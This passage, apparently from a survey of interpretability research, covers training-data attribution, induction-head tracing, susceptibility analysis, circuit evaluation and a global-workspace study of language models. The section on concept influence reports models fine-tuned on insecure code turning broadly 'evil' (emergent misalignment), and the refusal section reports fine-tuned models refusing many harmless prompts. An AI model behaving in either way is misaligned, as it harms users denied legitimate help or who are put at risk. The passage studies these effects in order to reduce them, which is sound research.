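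The experiment changed the training and measured the result, so it provides causal evidence about a behaviour in general, which a list of influential documents does not. But the larger models used the same text, so the experiment doesn't show whether the pattern holds in another corpus. Matlin and colleagues add that a low-compute classifier for toxic words might have worked as well.

In *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) studied how fine-tuning affects whether Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct refuses a request. Fine-tuning is the further training on example conversations that follows pretraining. They used thousands of harmful and harmless requests to fit a simple equation that predicts the probability of a refusal from 75 SAE features. They then took one training step on each of 200 example conversations and calculated how the equation would change. Some examples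 mostly affected features other than the intended ones, and leaving those examples out of fine-tuning improved accuracy by up to 4.5 percentage points.

The equation describes the model poorly. On a mixture of harmful and harmless requests, it predicted refusals correctly 69.6% of the time, while always giving the more common answer would have scored 68.0%. It beat that baseline by more on a balanced set of harmful requests, scoring 63.9% compared with 50%. The retraining result suggests that the method finds some unhelpful examples, but it explains only a small part of why the model refuses.

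Both studies treat influence as fixed, although an example that teaches a model something early in training may add nothing later. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) follows six sizes of Pythia model through training. One of its comparisons estimates how much a training step on text x would reduce the loss on a whole domain of held-out text:

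reduction in loss ≈ η ∇L(domain) · ∇L(x)

where η is the size of the step. The calculation uses the weights at each stage, so it can detect influence that has vanished by the end. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) also tracks influence from stage to stage. It compares its predictions with leave-one-out retraining in a toy model, where retraining is cheap, before moving on to Pythia.

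### Patterns in the corpus

Some tendencies are easier to explain by counting how often something appears in the training data than by scoring individual texts. For example, models often get obscure facts wrong, and the obvious explanation is that the training data rarely mentions them. Kandpal and colleagues found in 2023 that the accuracy of a model's answers correlates strongly with how often the two entities in a fact appear together in its training data.

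More recently, Sindlinger and colleagues tested a model trained on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia on 7,731 facts. They counted a fact as learned only if the model preferred the right answer under three different wordings. The model had learned 20.5% of the 3,221 facts whose entities appeared together at least ten times. It had learned 13.4% of all the facts, which implies only about 8% of the rest. A model that rates a false completion above the true one will tend to write something false, so this pattern probably accounts for some hallucinations (fluent but untrue statements).

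This correlation could be misleading, because famous places may be easier to learn about for other reasons. Removing the data is a better test. For every well-supported fact the model had learned, the researchers deleted all the sentences they could find that named both entities, as well as sentences that named only one if that entity was fairly rare. They then trained a new model, and accuracy on the 3,221 facts fell by just 3.2 points, to 17.3%.

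The net change is small because the new model gained some facts while losing others. The original model had learned about 660 of these facts, and the new one lost 261 of them, so it must have gained roughly 160 others. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute the gains to reduced competition between answers. For instance, with "Warsaw" mostly gone, the model can answer "Prague" for the capital of the Czech Republic.

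About 60% of the learned facts survived. The filter may have missed some sentences that used unusual names, but models can also get facts right without seeing them stated, for example by favouring common answers. Influence scores for the Wikipedia model fit this explanation, since 66% of the most influential sentences named only one of the two entities and 19% named both. A few stated the same relation about something else, such as the capital of Germany when the question was about France. Sindlinger and colleagues link this reliance on loosely related text to hallucination, but they did not test whether such sentences cause it.

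Grammar depended much more directly on the relevant training sentences. A model trained on 5.6 billion tokens chose the correct sentence in 86% of pairs that tested negative polarity items. A model trained without the sentences containing such items was correct in 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. This is among the clearest explanations based on training data, though the test had only 100 pairs and the researchers trained each model only once.

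### Finding matching text

Searching for identical wording connects a model's output with its training data using much less computation. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that does this for the OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI. The system searches 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens, roughly 900 times as much text as Grosse and colleagues scanned, and takes about four and a half seconds for a typical response.

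OLMoTrace uses an index of every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows it. To find the longest match starting at a given word, it finds where the response from that word onward would fall in the index and compares it with the entries on either side. It does this for every starting point in parallel. It then multiplies the frequencies of the tokens in each matching passage and keeps the passages with the lowest products, which favours long passages and unusual words. For a 458-token response, it would keep 23 passages. It retrieves up to ten documents for each passage and ranks them by their relevance to the whole conversation.

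When OLMo wrote that the Space Needle "was built for the 1962 World Fair", the system found the same words in its training data and linked to the source page. Such matches help with checking facts and detecting copied phrases. But Liu, Blanton and colleagues warn against treating them as causes of the output, or even as evidence that the output is true. The model might have produced the same sentence without that page.

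Matching can also miss real influence. It could never connect an English training text with an answer in Korean, and even small changes can defeat it. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on computer code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace still did well on snippets of 7 tokens, but on those longer than 15, it scored 30 to 45 points below a rival method at ranking the true source highly. Longer snippets contained more renamed variables, which interrupted the match.

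### Whose training data can outsiders inspect?

Developers usually keep training data secret, and OLMo is the clearest exception among the models discussed here. Anyone can examine the data from every stage of OLMo-2-32B-Instruct's training, including the final stage on instructions and feedback. The earlier OLMo-1B was trained on *Dolma* (2024), an open corpus of three trillion tokens. Pythia's developers released both the training text and the order in which it was used, which is why so many studies of influence during training use the Pythia models.

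The developers of StableLM 2, by contrast, did not disclose the composition of its two trillion tokens of training data. Habibi and colleagues could study a Llama model because they supplied the 200 fine-tuning examples themselves, but their results don't cover what the model had learned before fine-tuning. Grosse and colleagues could search the pretraining data of larger models because the study took place at Anthropic, which had trained them. An outsider repeating that study would have to use an open model, and could not assume that the same texts had shaped it and Anthropic's models.

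## Can a component be traced to the data that formed it?

An influence function can also estimate how training texts affect how well one attention head does its job. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, used this to search for the training texts behind induction heads and previous-token heads in four small Pythia models. They then retrained the models with those texts removed or repeated. Their results suggest that researchers can find text that makes an induction head form sooner, but that the head's existence doesn't depend on any small set of texts.

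### From a head to its training texts

The first step is to find a head and the period when it forms. Chen and colleagues saved their models often during training and used repeated random sequences to measure how strongly each head attended to the token that induction would predict. In Pythia-14M, which has 14 million parameters, they chose head 3.3. Its attention to that token rose from about 0.1, the noise level, to between 0.4 and 0.5, with most of the rise between steps 1,000 and 2,000. They examined all of the roughly one million training sequences from this window and none from outside it.

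The next step is to define a probe, a formula that measures the head's function and has a gradient. For a previous-token head, the probe is the average attention to the previous token on random sequences. For an induction head, it is the amount the head itself adds to the logit of the right token:

f = average over sequences of Σₜ hₜ · u(yₜ)

Here hₜ is the head's output at position t, yₜ is the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence, and u(yₜ) is the part of the final matrix that corresponds to yₜ. This is direct logit attribution again, without the final normalisation.

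The last step is to compute each training text's influence on f. The formula and the EK-FAC approximation are the same as for a model's output, except that the gradients cover only the head's own weights. They cover all four of an induction head's matrices, but for a previous-token head they cover only the Q and K matrices, which determine where it attends. A head in Pythia-14M has about 16,000 weights, roughly a thousandth of the model, so the calculation takes much less computation than influence over the whole network. Tracing a head took 11.6 GPU hours in Pythia-14M and 384 in OLMo-2-7B, or 33 times the computation for a model 500 times the size.

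The restriction also means the formula doesn't count a text's indirect effects on a head. An induction head depends on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, so a text could help the induction head form by strengthening the previous-token head first. Chen and colleagues accept this omission because including indirect effects would make it hard to tell which of the two heads a text had affected.

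### Deleting and repeating the texts

To test the scores, Chen and colleagues retrained models with 14, 31, 70 and 160 million parameters, keeping the original data order, settings and random seeds. In the deletion runs, the model saw the highest-scoring sequences but did not update its weights on them. In the repetition runs, it received extra copies. The number of selected sequences was usually about 10% of those in the window, for example 100,000 of 1,024,000. (Chen and colleagues give 10% as the maximum, but their settings imply 12% for the repetition run on the largest model's induction head.)

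Deleting these sequences delayed or weakened the target head, while deleting as many random ones had almost no effect. Repeating these sequences made the head form sooner than repeating random ones did. Both results held for both types of head.

The selected sequences might work better than random text only because they contain more repeated phrases. A stricter control therefore used text that matched them in repeated two- and three-token phrases, subject area and predictability. The selected sequences still worked better. They also worked better than sequences chosen with a probe that measured only where the head attends, so measuring copying as well seems to matter.

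However, the heads eventually reached similar scores whether Chen and colleagues had deleted the influential text or repeated it. The choice of data changed how fast the heads formed much more than how strong they became. The heads developed even without the influential text, so Chen and colleagues go too far when they describe it as necessary.

Other results suggest that induction heads form from a broad range of text. The influential sequences were spread evenly over the window, so a surge in them doesn't explain the sudden rise in the head's score. Influential sequences from earlier or later in training worked when the researchers swapped them into steps 1,400 to 1,500. The head's score still rose when the model learned from only a random 5% of the text in the window. In Pythia-14M, the top 10% of sequences accounted for at most half of the total influence.

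An earlier study, *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data* (2023), similarly found no small subset of examples that was critical to learning a concept. This makes sense for induction, because nearly all text repeats names and phrases. It may not hold for a component that handles something rare, such as a head for one programming language, and the retraining experiments did not include such a component.

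It is also doubtful whether the method traces one particular head. In Pythia-14M, the sequences chosen for head 3.3 had about ten times as much influence on the other induction heads as on most heads of other kinds, and adding or deleting those sequences changed the other induction heads too. In Pythia-160M, the interventions strengthened some heads and weakened others, and one head's induction score fell by 0.26. The data seems to promote induction somewhere in the model, and how the heads interact partly determines which head performs it.

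### What the influential texts look like

Many of the highest-scoring sequences were very repetitive. They included LaTeX math, computer code, database rows, XML files with long, nearly identical blocks of encoded data, and a nonsense string that repeated "Aczg". A model can predict much of this text by finding the earlier copy and continuing it, so even a weak induction head reduces the loss considerably.

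The claim that LaTeX and XML in particular speed up induction heads comes from reading the top samples. Removing all the LaTeX from a corpus and retraining would test it directly. The evidence that repetitive structure matters in general is better. Chen and colleagues had another language model, DeepSeek-V3, extract about 900 patterns from the 2,000 most influential sequences for Pythia-14M and write programs that generate new text with the same structure. Adding this artificial text raised induction scores at the end of the window by 10% to 16% in the four models. In Pythia-14M, the score was 0.485 instead of 0.432.

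Puzzlingly, patterns from the 14-million-parameter model raised the 160-million-parameter model's score by 9.8%, while patterns from the larger model's own influential texts raised it by only 2.6%. Chen and colleagues conclude that the same patterns drive induction in models of different sizes. The result could also mean that the effect varies a lot from one set of patterns to another.

Chen and colleagues also traced induction heads in two larger models, OLMo-2-1B and OLMo-2-7B. The top texts for these heads included alphabetical word lists, numbered episode titles and a table that paired months with figures. In these texts a template repeats while its contents change, and the researchers suggest that larger models respond to more abstract kinds of repetition. Because of the cost, they did not retrain either model, so nobody has tested whether these texts affect the heads.

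### Do induction heads cause in-context learning?

Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads account for most in-context learning, but their causal evidence was strongest for small models without MLP layers. Crosbie and Shutova (2025) later disabled induction heads in trained models and found that the models learned less from examples in the prompt, which suggests that they relied on those heads.

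Chen and colleagues measured in-context learning on Wikipedia text with almost the same score that Olsson and colleagues used, comparing the losses on late and early tokens. When they repeated the influential texts in training, induction heads formed sooner and the score improved along with them. Deleting the texts delayed both. The experiment used Pythia models, which have MLP layers, so it extends the evidence beyond attention-only models.

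Chen and colleagues call this direct causal evidence, but they changed the data, not the heads. Repetitive text could also improve other components that use earlier tokens, and those components might explain some or all of the improvement in in-context learning. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that hidden causes of this kind are possible. A cleaner experiment would add the repetitive text while preventing induction heads from forming, and check whether in-context learning still improved.

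The training experiment avoids the unnatural internal states that ablation can cause, so the two kinds of evidence make a stronger case together than either alone. But Chen and colleagues' models have at most 160 million parameters, and a lower loss on late tokens is not the same as learning a new task from a few examples.

### Measuring how heads respond to data

*Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also connects heads to data, using a quantity from physics called susceptibility, which measures how strongly a material responds to a small outside change, such as a magnetic field. In a language model, it measures how strongly one head responds when one token, in its context, is made slightly more common in the training data.

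They estimate this without changing the data. Starting from the trained model, they make many small random changes to the head's weights while everything else stays fixed. Each step also pulls the weights towards low loss and back towards their trained values. At every step they record two losses, from which they compute

χ = −Cov[φ(w), ℓ(w) − L(w)]

Here L(w) is the average loss over all text, φ(w) is how far L(w) is above its value in the trained model, and ℓ(w) is the loss on the one token being studied. Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to rise together. Baker and colleagues prove that this formula gives the rate at which the average of φ would change if that token became more common.

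Suppose we change a head's weights slightly, and then a little more.

| | Trained weights | Small change | Larger change | χ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss over all text | 3.00 | 3.10 | 3.20 | |
| Loss on token 1 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 1.30 | −0.020 |
| Loss on token 2 | 2.00 | 1.80 | 1.60 | +0.020 |
| Loss on token 3 | 1.00 | 1.05 | 1.10 | +0.003 |

Damaging the head makes token 1 much harder to predict, so the token's susceptibility is negative. In Baker and colleagues' terms, the head "expresses" this token. Damaging the head makes token 2 easier to predict, so its susceptibility is positive and the head "suppresses" it.

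A positive χ can mean either that a head makes a token harder to predict or that it helps with that token less than with the average one. Token 3 is an example of the second case. Its loss also rises when the head is worse, so the head helps to predict it, but χ is positive because the loss rises by less than the average token's. Baker and colleagues explain the sign using a version of the formula without L(w), in which token 3 would have a negative χ. In their analysis, though, they subtract each head's average over all tokens, which makes the sign relative to the average again.

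### The table of tokens and heads

The susceptibilities form a table with a row for each token in its context and a column for each head. Heads that respond to the same data have similar columns. Baker and colleagues made such a table for a 3-million-parameter model with two layers of eight heads each and no MLP layers. They used 20,000 tokens from each of several kinds of text and ran principal component analysis on each layer separately.

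| Component | Share of variance, first layer | Share of variance, second layer | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.34% | 99.14% | Where words begin and end |
| 2 | 1.83% | 0.39% | Induction |
| 3 | 0.73% | 0.11% | Closing brackets, less clearly |

The first component is almost the same for every head. Susceptibilities tend to be negative for tokens that start a word and positive for tokens that end one. So nearly all the variation in the table is between tokens rather than between heads.

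The induction circuit appears in the second component. Earlier work on this model identified two induction heads, two previous-token heads and a head that attends to the current token as parts of the circuit. All five had positive values in this component, and all the other heads had negative ones. If the signs were random, those in the second layer would match the known circuit about once in 128 tries. The pattern also appeared in all four models that Baker and colleagues trained from different random starting points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

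Still, the method recovered a circuit that the researchers already knew. Without the earlier work, they would have had to recognise induction in a component that holds less than 2% of the variance in one layer and less than 0.4% in the other. The third component shows how difficult it can be to identify what a component does, since it includes three heads known to help match brackets but also one whose role is unclear.

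Baker and colleagues found that a head's susceptibilities were only very weakly correlated with the change in loss from removing it, so susceptibilities provide information that ablation doesn't. The main technical worry is that researchers don't yet understand well how the settings for randomly sampling weights affect the estimates. The method also needs a separate set of samples for each head, which takes a lot of compute in large models.

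### Clusters, and a test by retraining

In *Towards Spectroscopy* (January 2026), Gordon, Baker and colleagues applied the method to Pythia-14M and 780,000 tokens from 13 kinds of text. They described each token by its susceptibilities across the model's heads and looked for groups of tokens with similar values. They removed the part of the response that all heads share, which had dominated the earlier analysis.

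This gave 510 clusters. Many of them distinguish between uses of the same token. For example, an asterisk falls into one set of clusters when it means multiplication and into another when it marks italics. Other clusters group different tokens, such as "will", "must", "should" and "would" after a subject. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the labels and the researchers checked them. In a random sample of 30 clusters, most had a single theme that fitted more than 90% of their tokens.

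About half of the clusters, 259 of the 510, matched an SAE feature from Pythia-70M. This is moderately reassuring, since the two methods work very differently. But the features came from another model, and a match required only that a feature be unusually active on the cluster's tokens. The clusters from Pythia-14M also remained clustered when Gordon and colleagues recomputed the susceptibilities in models with between 31 million and 1.4 billion parameters. But when they searched for clusters in the larger models, they found only 241 to 358. Larger models presumably distinguish more patterns, so the method seems to lose detail as models grow.

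The clusters show which kinds of text the heads respond to in similar ways. They don't establish that this text formed the heads. Neither Baker and colleagues nor Gordon and colleagues retrained a model to test this.

Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, supplied such a test by running the calculation backwards. If dh is a small change in how often each token occurs and dμ is the resulting change in the heads' responses, then

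dμ = χ dh

where χ is now the whole table, with heads as rows and tokens as columns. To produce a desired change in the heads, one solves for the smallest change in the data that would cause it:

dh = χ⁺ dμ

χ⁺ is the pseudoinverse, which plays the role of 1/χ for a table that has no exact inverse. The calculation is simple when the goal is to change one circuit that χ already pairs with one pattern in the data. If a unit of the pattern changes the circuit by 2 units, half a unit of the pattern changes it by 1.

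Wang and Murfet used the second component in the 3-million-parameter model, the one associated with induction. Giving more weight to the tokens most typical of induction made the induction circuit form sooner, while giving them less weight delayed or prevented it. Prevention would be a stronger effect than Chen and colleagues found, but the model is much smaller, and Wang and Murfet reweighted tokens throughout training instead of editing whole sequences in one window.

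Wang and Murfet also tried to control which of two algorithms a transformer learned. The model was trained to judge whether brackets were balanced, using examples on which counting opening and closing brackets gave the same answers as checking that they were properly nested. The two algorithms give different answers on a sequence such as ")(", which has equal numbers of each bracket but isn't properly nested. Wang and Murfet calculated which examples would affect the two solutions most differently and changed those examples' weights in training, which shifted the proportion of models that learned each algorithm. Here the data affected the outcome of training as well as its speed, probably because two solutions were competing.

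### Tracing a concept or a policy

Some behaviours have no known head or circuit to trace. For these, *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) uses a direction in the model's internal vectors that stands for a concept, such as "evil" or flattery. It replaces the target of the ordinary influence formula with v · a(x), the strength of the concept's direction v in the internal vector a(x) on some test text. This is meant to find training examples that share the concept, not just the wording of a particular output.

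Kowal and colleagues tested this on fine-tuning data that causes emergent misalignment. This happens when training on a narrow kind of bad example, such as insecure code, makes a model behave badly on unrelated topics. Each of the four datasets had equal numbers of harmless and bad examples. They ranked the examples, removed the most influential and retrained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. In every setting, this substantially reduced the unwanted trait, as scored by another language model. For the trait "evil" in the Qwen model, their method did best on all four datasets.

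Two methods that need less computation often did about as well as ordinary influence functions. Kowal and colleagues show that both are rough approximations of the full calculation.

| Method | What it compares | Time for 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Concept Influence | Gradients, corrected for curvature | 1,170 seconds |
| Projection difference | Concept strength in the training answer and in the model's own answer | 142 seconds |
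| Vector filter | Concept strength in the training answer alone | 57 seconds |

Suppose the concept's strength is 5 in one training answer and 3 in another, while the model's own answers to the same prompts score 4.5 and 0. The vector filter ranks the first example higher, but the projection difference ranks the second higher (3 versus 0.5) because the model already behaves almost as the first example would teach it to.

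The vector filter searches for text that contains the concept, but it doesn't estimate what training on that text would do. Its success suggests that searching is often enough when half of a dataset is plainly bad. Finding the source of a concept in a pretraining corpus would be much harder, because the relevant text may be rare and may not look like the behaviour it leads to.

Habibi and colleagues trace changes in an equation that predicts refusals from SAE features. They fit its coefficients W with ridge regression:

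W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ XᵀY

X holds the activations of the 75 features on each prompt, Y holds the log-probability that the model answers "I can't", and λ keeps the coefficients W from becoming too large. A training step can change W by changing how the model represents the prompts (X) or how likely it is to refuse them (Y), and the method measures the two effects separately. One training example, a refusal to write a story about murdering a warthog, strengthened the link between violence and refusal, as one would hope, but also strengthened the link between refusal and features for religious and ethnic groups.

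The retraining result is weaker than the reported gain of 4.5 percentage points suggests. It comes from 200 test prompts, half harmful and half harmless. The scores imply these counts:

| Model | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 74 | 4 |
| Fine-tuned on all 200 examples | 97 | 38 |
| After automatic removal of flagged examples | 96 | 36 |
| After removal with human review | 96 | 28 |

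The gain was nine prompts, and it required a person to review the flagged examples. Automatic removal gained only one prompt. The original model got more prompts right overall than any of the fine-tuned ones, though it refused fewer harmful requests. Habibi and colleagues trained each version once and did not remove random examples for comparison, so they present the result as preliminary.

### Using heads to choose training data

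Hua, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *AttentionInfluence*, reverse the direction and use attention heads to select training text. They look for retrieval heads, which attend to a piece of information earlier in the prompt while the model copies it out. To find them, they gave a model with 1.3 billion parameters 800 prompts that paired random keys with sentences and asked for the sentence belonging to one key. They then disabled the 5% of heads that did the most copying and measured how much the loss rose on each text in a corpus:

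score = (loss without the heads − normal loss) / normal loss

If the loss on a text rises from 2.0 to 2.5, the score is 0.25. Hua and colleagues kept the highest-scoring 20% of texts within each domain, since losses on code and prose aren't comparable. These texts held 73.1 billion of the corpus's 241 billion tokens, or about 30%, so the method tends to select longer texts.

They trained two 7-billion-parameter models on a trillion tokens each, one on the corpus and the other on the corpus plus extra copies of the selected texts. The extra copies raised the average benchmark score from 44.5 to 45.3. Scores rose from 21.0 to 23.7 on school mathematics problems and from 23.0 to 26.6 on programming, but some fell, including a test of common-sense pronoun resolution, from 70.2 to 68.0. The selection evidently helps with some tasks, but the gains alone don't show that retrieval heads are essential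 to it, since disabling other heads might have picked out similar texts.

A high score means a text is hard to predict without the retrieval heads. Hua and colleagues computed the score when the heads already existed, so it doesn't show that the text helped to create them.

### What retraining has confirmed

These methods all connect a model's internals to its data, but they change and measure different things.

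| Work | What changes in the calculation | What it measures | What retraining tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | The weight of one training text | A head's performance on a probe | Speed of head formation, in models up to 160M parameters |
| Baker and colleagues; Gordon and colleagues | The frequency of one token in context | The response of each head | Nothing |
| Wang and Murfet | The frequencies of many tokens together | The response of a chosen circuit | Formation of the induction circuit, in a 3M-parameter model |
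| Kowal and colleagues | The weight of one fine-tuning example | The strength of a concept | Unwanted traits, in 7B and 8B models |
| Habibi and colleagues | One training step on one example | Coefficients of an equation for refusal | Refusals, in a 3B model, without a random control |
| Hua and colleagues | Whether retrieval heads are active | The rise in loss on a text | Benchmark scores, in a 7B model |

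The experiments on the larger models confirm that a method can select useful or harmful data. But they measured only the finished model's behaviour, so they don't show that the data acted through the component or concept used to select it. Only Chen and colleagues and Wang and Murfet changed the data and then checked the heads again. Hua and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter models that would allow a similar check at a much larger scale. If the selected texts help form retrieval heads, those heads should be stronger, or have appeared earlier, in the model that received the extra copies.

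## How much of a model do these explanations cover?

Even if researchers traced every head to its training data, they would still need to know how much of the model they had explained. They can test this by replacing part of the model with something that does only what the explanation says, running the model on ordinary text, and measuring how much worse its predictions get. This is more informative than the share of heads that have a description (62% in the case of MAPS), because some of those heads may hardly affect the predictions. McDougall and colleagues tested copy suppression this way and found that it explained 76.9% of the effect of the one head they tested.

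### Loss recovered

Kissane and colleagues applied the same idea to whole attention layers. They replaced a layer's real output with the version their SAE had rebuilt and calculated the loss recovered:

loss recovered = 1 − (E − I) / (R − I)

Here I is the intact model's loss, E is the loss with the explanation in place of the part, and R is the loss with the part removed (in this case, set to zero). Suppose I is 3.0, R is 8.0 and E is 3.5. Removing the part raises the loss by 5.0, and replacing it with the explanation raises the loss by only 0.5, so the explanation recovers 90% of the loss caused by removal.

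A loss increase of 0.5 is large for a language model, even though the percentage makes the explanation sound nearly complete. On a typical token, the probability of the correct token falls to about 61% of its former value, since e^(−0.5) is 0.61. The percentage also depends on how much removal raises the loss. In each row below, the intact model has a loss of 3.0 and the explanation is equally inaccurate.

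| Loss with the part removed | Loss with the explanation in place | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 3.5 | 50% |
| 8.0 | 3.5 | 90% |
| 13.0 | 3.5 | 95% |

Averaging over tokens can hide rare failures too. If an explanation raises the loss by 10 on one token in 10,000 and is perfect elsewhere, the average loss rises by 0.001. With the numbers in the second row, that explanation would recover 99.98%.

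In GPT-2 small, Kissane and colleagues' SAEs recovered between 76% and 99%, depending on the layer. In Gemma-2B, their largest model, they tested only one layer, where the SAE recovered 75%. These figures measure how well an SAE rebuilds a vector, not how well anyone understands its features. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025) proposes a stricter test, in which researchers predict each feature's strength from its written explanation and run the model on the predictions. Gao says that every existing method scores exactly zero on the strongest tests researchers can devise, so they have to use weaker ones.

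Larger SAEs leave a smaller error, but Nanda and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, see no sign that the error will disappear. Their team at Google DeepMind spent much of 2024 on SAEs. They point out that larger SAEs find new concepts in what smaller ones left as error, so the error isn't just noise. They also came to doubt the error as a measure, because nobody knows how small it must be for an SAE to be good enough for a given purpose.

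### How errors accumulate

Explaining a whole model means replacing many layers at once. If each of twelve layers kept 95% of the performance and the losses multiplied, about 54% would remain (0.95¹²). With 80 layers, less than 2% would remain. To keep 95% overall, each layer would have to keep 99.6% in a twelve-layer model and 99.94% in an 80-layer model.

Multiplying Kissane and colleagues' figures for the twelve attention layers of GPT-2 small gives about 14%. This is only an illustration, because each layer's percentage has a different baseline, and later layers might correct an early error or make it worse. Measuring the combined effect would require replacing all twelve layers in the same run, and even then the MLP layers would run as normal and remain unexplained.

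### Causal scrubbing

An SAE can accurately reconstruct a layer's output without showing which information the layer used to compute it. Causal scrubbing tests claims about that information. The researcher makes changes inside the model that should not affect its behavior if the explanation is right, then checks whether the behavior stays the same.

In the earlier example, "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", the head attends to "sat" only because the token before it was "cat", according to the simple account of induction. A researcher can therefore compute the head's key for that position from an unrelated text, as long as the token before it is also "cat". The value can come from any text with "sat" in the right place. For components that the explanation leaves out, the researcher uses outputs from randomly chosen texts. The researcher makes all these swaps in one run and calculates the loss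 recovered. If the loss rises sharply, the model was using information that is irrelevant according to the explanation.

Head 5.1 of GPT-2 small should do badly on this test, because it responds mainly when at least two tokens in a row match, and the swap preserves only one. Checking only that the head matters for induction would not reveal this problem.

However, an explanation can also pass by claiming very little. An explanation in which every token matters at every step allows no swaps, so the loss can't rise. A high score is impressive only when the explanation allows many swaps.

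Gao thinks that circuits should eventually pass causal scrubbing or a successor to it. The circuits that he and his colleagues at OpenAI found in sparse models have passed an easier test, in which the models could still do each task after the researchers set every component outside the circuit to its average value over general training text. Wang and colleagues' test of the Mary-and-John circuit was easier still, because their averages came only from sentences with the same grammar.

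### Proofs of performance

All these tests use a sample of texts, so they can miss failures on texts outside the sample. A proof of performance guarantees a minimum accuracy over every possible input. The proof also tests whether an explanation is short and sufficient, because a good explanation makes the proof shorter.

Suppose a model reads four numbers from 0 to 63, followed by an equals sign, and should output the largest. Running it on all 64⁴ inputs would prove its accuracy, but that takes about 16.8 million runs and requires no understanding. Now suppose someone explains that a single head attends from the equals sign to the largest number and copies it. (To keep this simple, assume that the order of the numbers doesn't matter and that nothing else affects the answer.)

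The proof then needs the head's attention score for each of the 64 numbers and a 64 × 64 table of how copying each number changes the score of each possible answer. If each number's attention score is at least 5 higher than that of the next number down, the largest number in any input gets at least 1/(1 + 3e⁻⁵), or 98%, of the attention after the softmax. If its lead in the answer scores is always too big for the other 2% of attention to overturn, the model is right on every input. Proving this takes about 4,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million runs of the model.

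A gap in the explanation weakens the guarantee. For example, if 40 and 41 had nearly equal attention scores, the proof would no longer cover inputs where those were the two largest numbers. A vague explanation such as "the head compares the numbers" would provide no shortcut.

The main drawback is that a proof has to assume the worst about anything the explanation omits. Many small, irregular effects might nearly always cancel out in practice, but the proof must allow for the case where they all add up. Such proofs are much harder for language, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ possible texts of 20 tokens, and most of them have no single correct next word that could be used to define accuracy.

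### Different explanations that fit equally well

Competing explanations of the same network can pass the same test. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied this in networks small enough for them to list every candidate explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed "exclusive or" (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to compute XOR, such as checking that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1, or checking whether the first input is 1 and the second is 0, or the reverse.

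| A | B | At least one | Not both | A without B | B without A | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two methods always give the same answer but take different intermediate steps, and even looking inside the network may not reveal which one it uses. Méloux and colleagues tested two candidate algorithms for XOR. They changed an intermediate value in the algorithm, made the matching change in the neurons, and checked whether the outputs still agreed. Both algorithms passed perfectly, and each matched several different groups of neurons. When the researchers started from circuits instead, they found many that computed XOR without error, and each had several valid interpretations.

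With only four possible inputs, a wrong explanation has few chances to fail, so the problem may be less severe in larger tasks. But researchers have found signs of it in language models too. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) defines circuit non-uniqueness as two different circuits both nearly matching the full model's performance on a task, and calls it strong if the circuits overlap very little. The overlap is the number of connections they share divided by the number found in either, so two circuits of 100 connections that share 20 overlap by 20/180, or 11%. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tests every subset of selected groups of neurons in models from three families. Alternative groups were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high.

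Sometimes the model does contain several mechanisms. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes earlier work on Llama-2 7B in which several pathways wrote the answer at the same time. In that case, a complete explanation would include them all.

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted circuits for six tasks in five models, using attention heads and MLP blocks as the components. Removing a task's circuit lowered accuracy on that task about as much as removing another task's circuit did, because the circuits shared most of their components even when the tasks were unrelated. Such a circuit may consist largely of components that the model needs for almost any task. Circuits made of individual neurons were more specific to their tasks but much less consistent within a task.

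How much this matters depends on what the explanation is for. Méloux and colleagues suggest that one could accept any explanation that predicts the model's behaviour or helps people control it. They think researchers who want to know what the model computes will need stricter criteria or several kinds of evidence together.

### A claim about the whole model

Most global explanations start from a model's components and try to build up to the whole model. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, start from what a model could put into words. In this Anthropic study, they argue that Claude Sonnet 4.5 uses a small set of internal representations for reports and flexible reasoning, while much of its other processing does not involve them. They borrow the idea from global workspace theory in neuroscience, which holds that information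 becomes consciously accessible when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised processes. They take no position on whether the model has experiences.

To find these representations, they measure how a small change in the residual stream affects what the model goes on to say:

J = average of ∂z / ∂h

Here h is the residual stream at some position in the chosen layer, and z is the residual stream after the last layer, at the same position or a later one. Averaging over 1,000 texts removes effects peculiar to one context. Multiplying an internal vector by J and then by the model's final matrix gives every token a score for how strongly the vector disposes the model to output it. Each token therefore has its own direction in the residual stream. Gurnee and colleagues use "J-space" to mean the vectors formed by combining a few of these directions, usually no more than 25.

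When Sonnet 4.5 processed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the direction for "spider" was active in the middle layers, though the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing it with the direction for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such prompts, the same kind of swap produced the expected new answer 70% of the time for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

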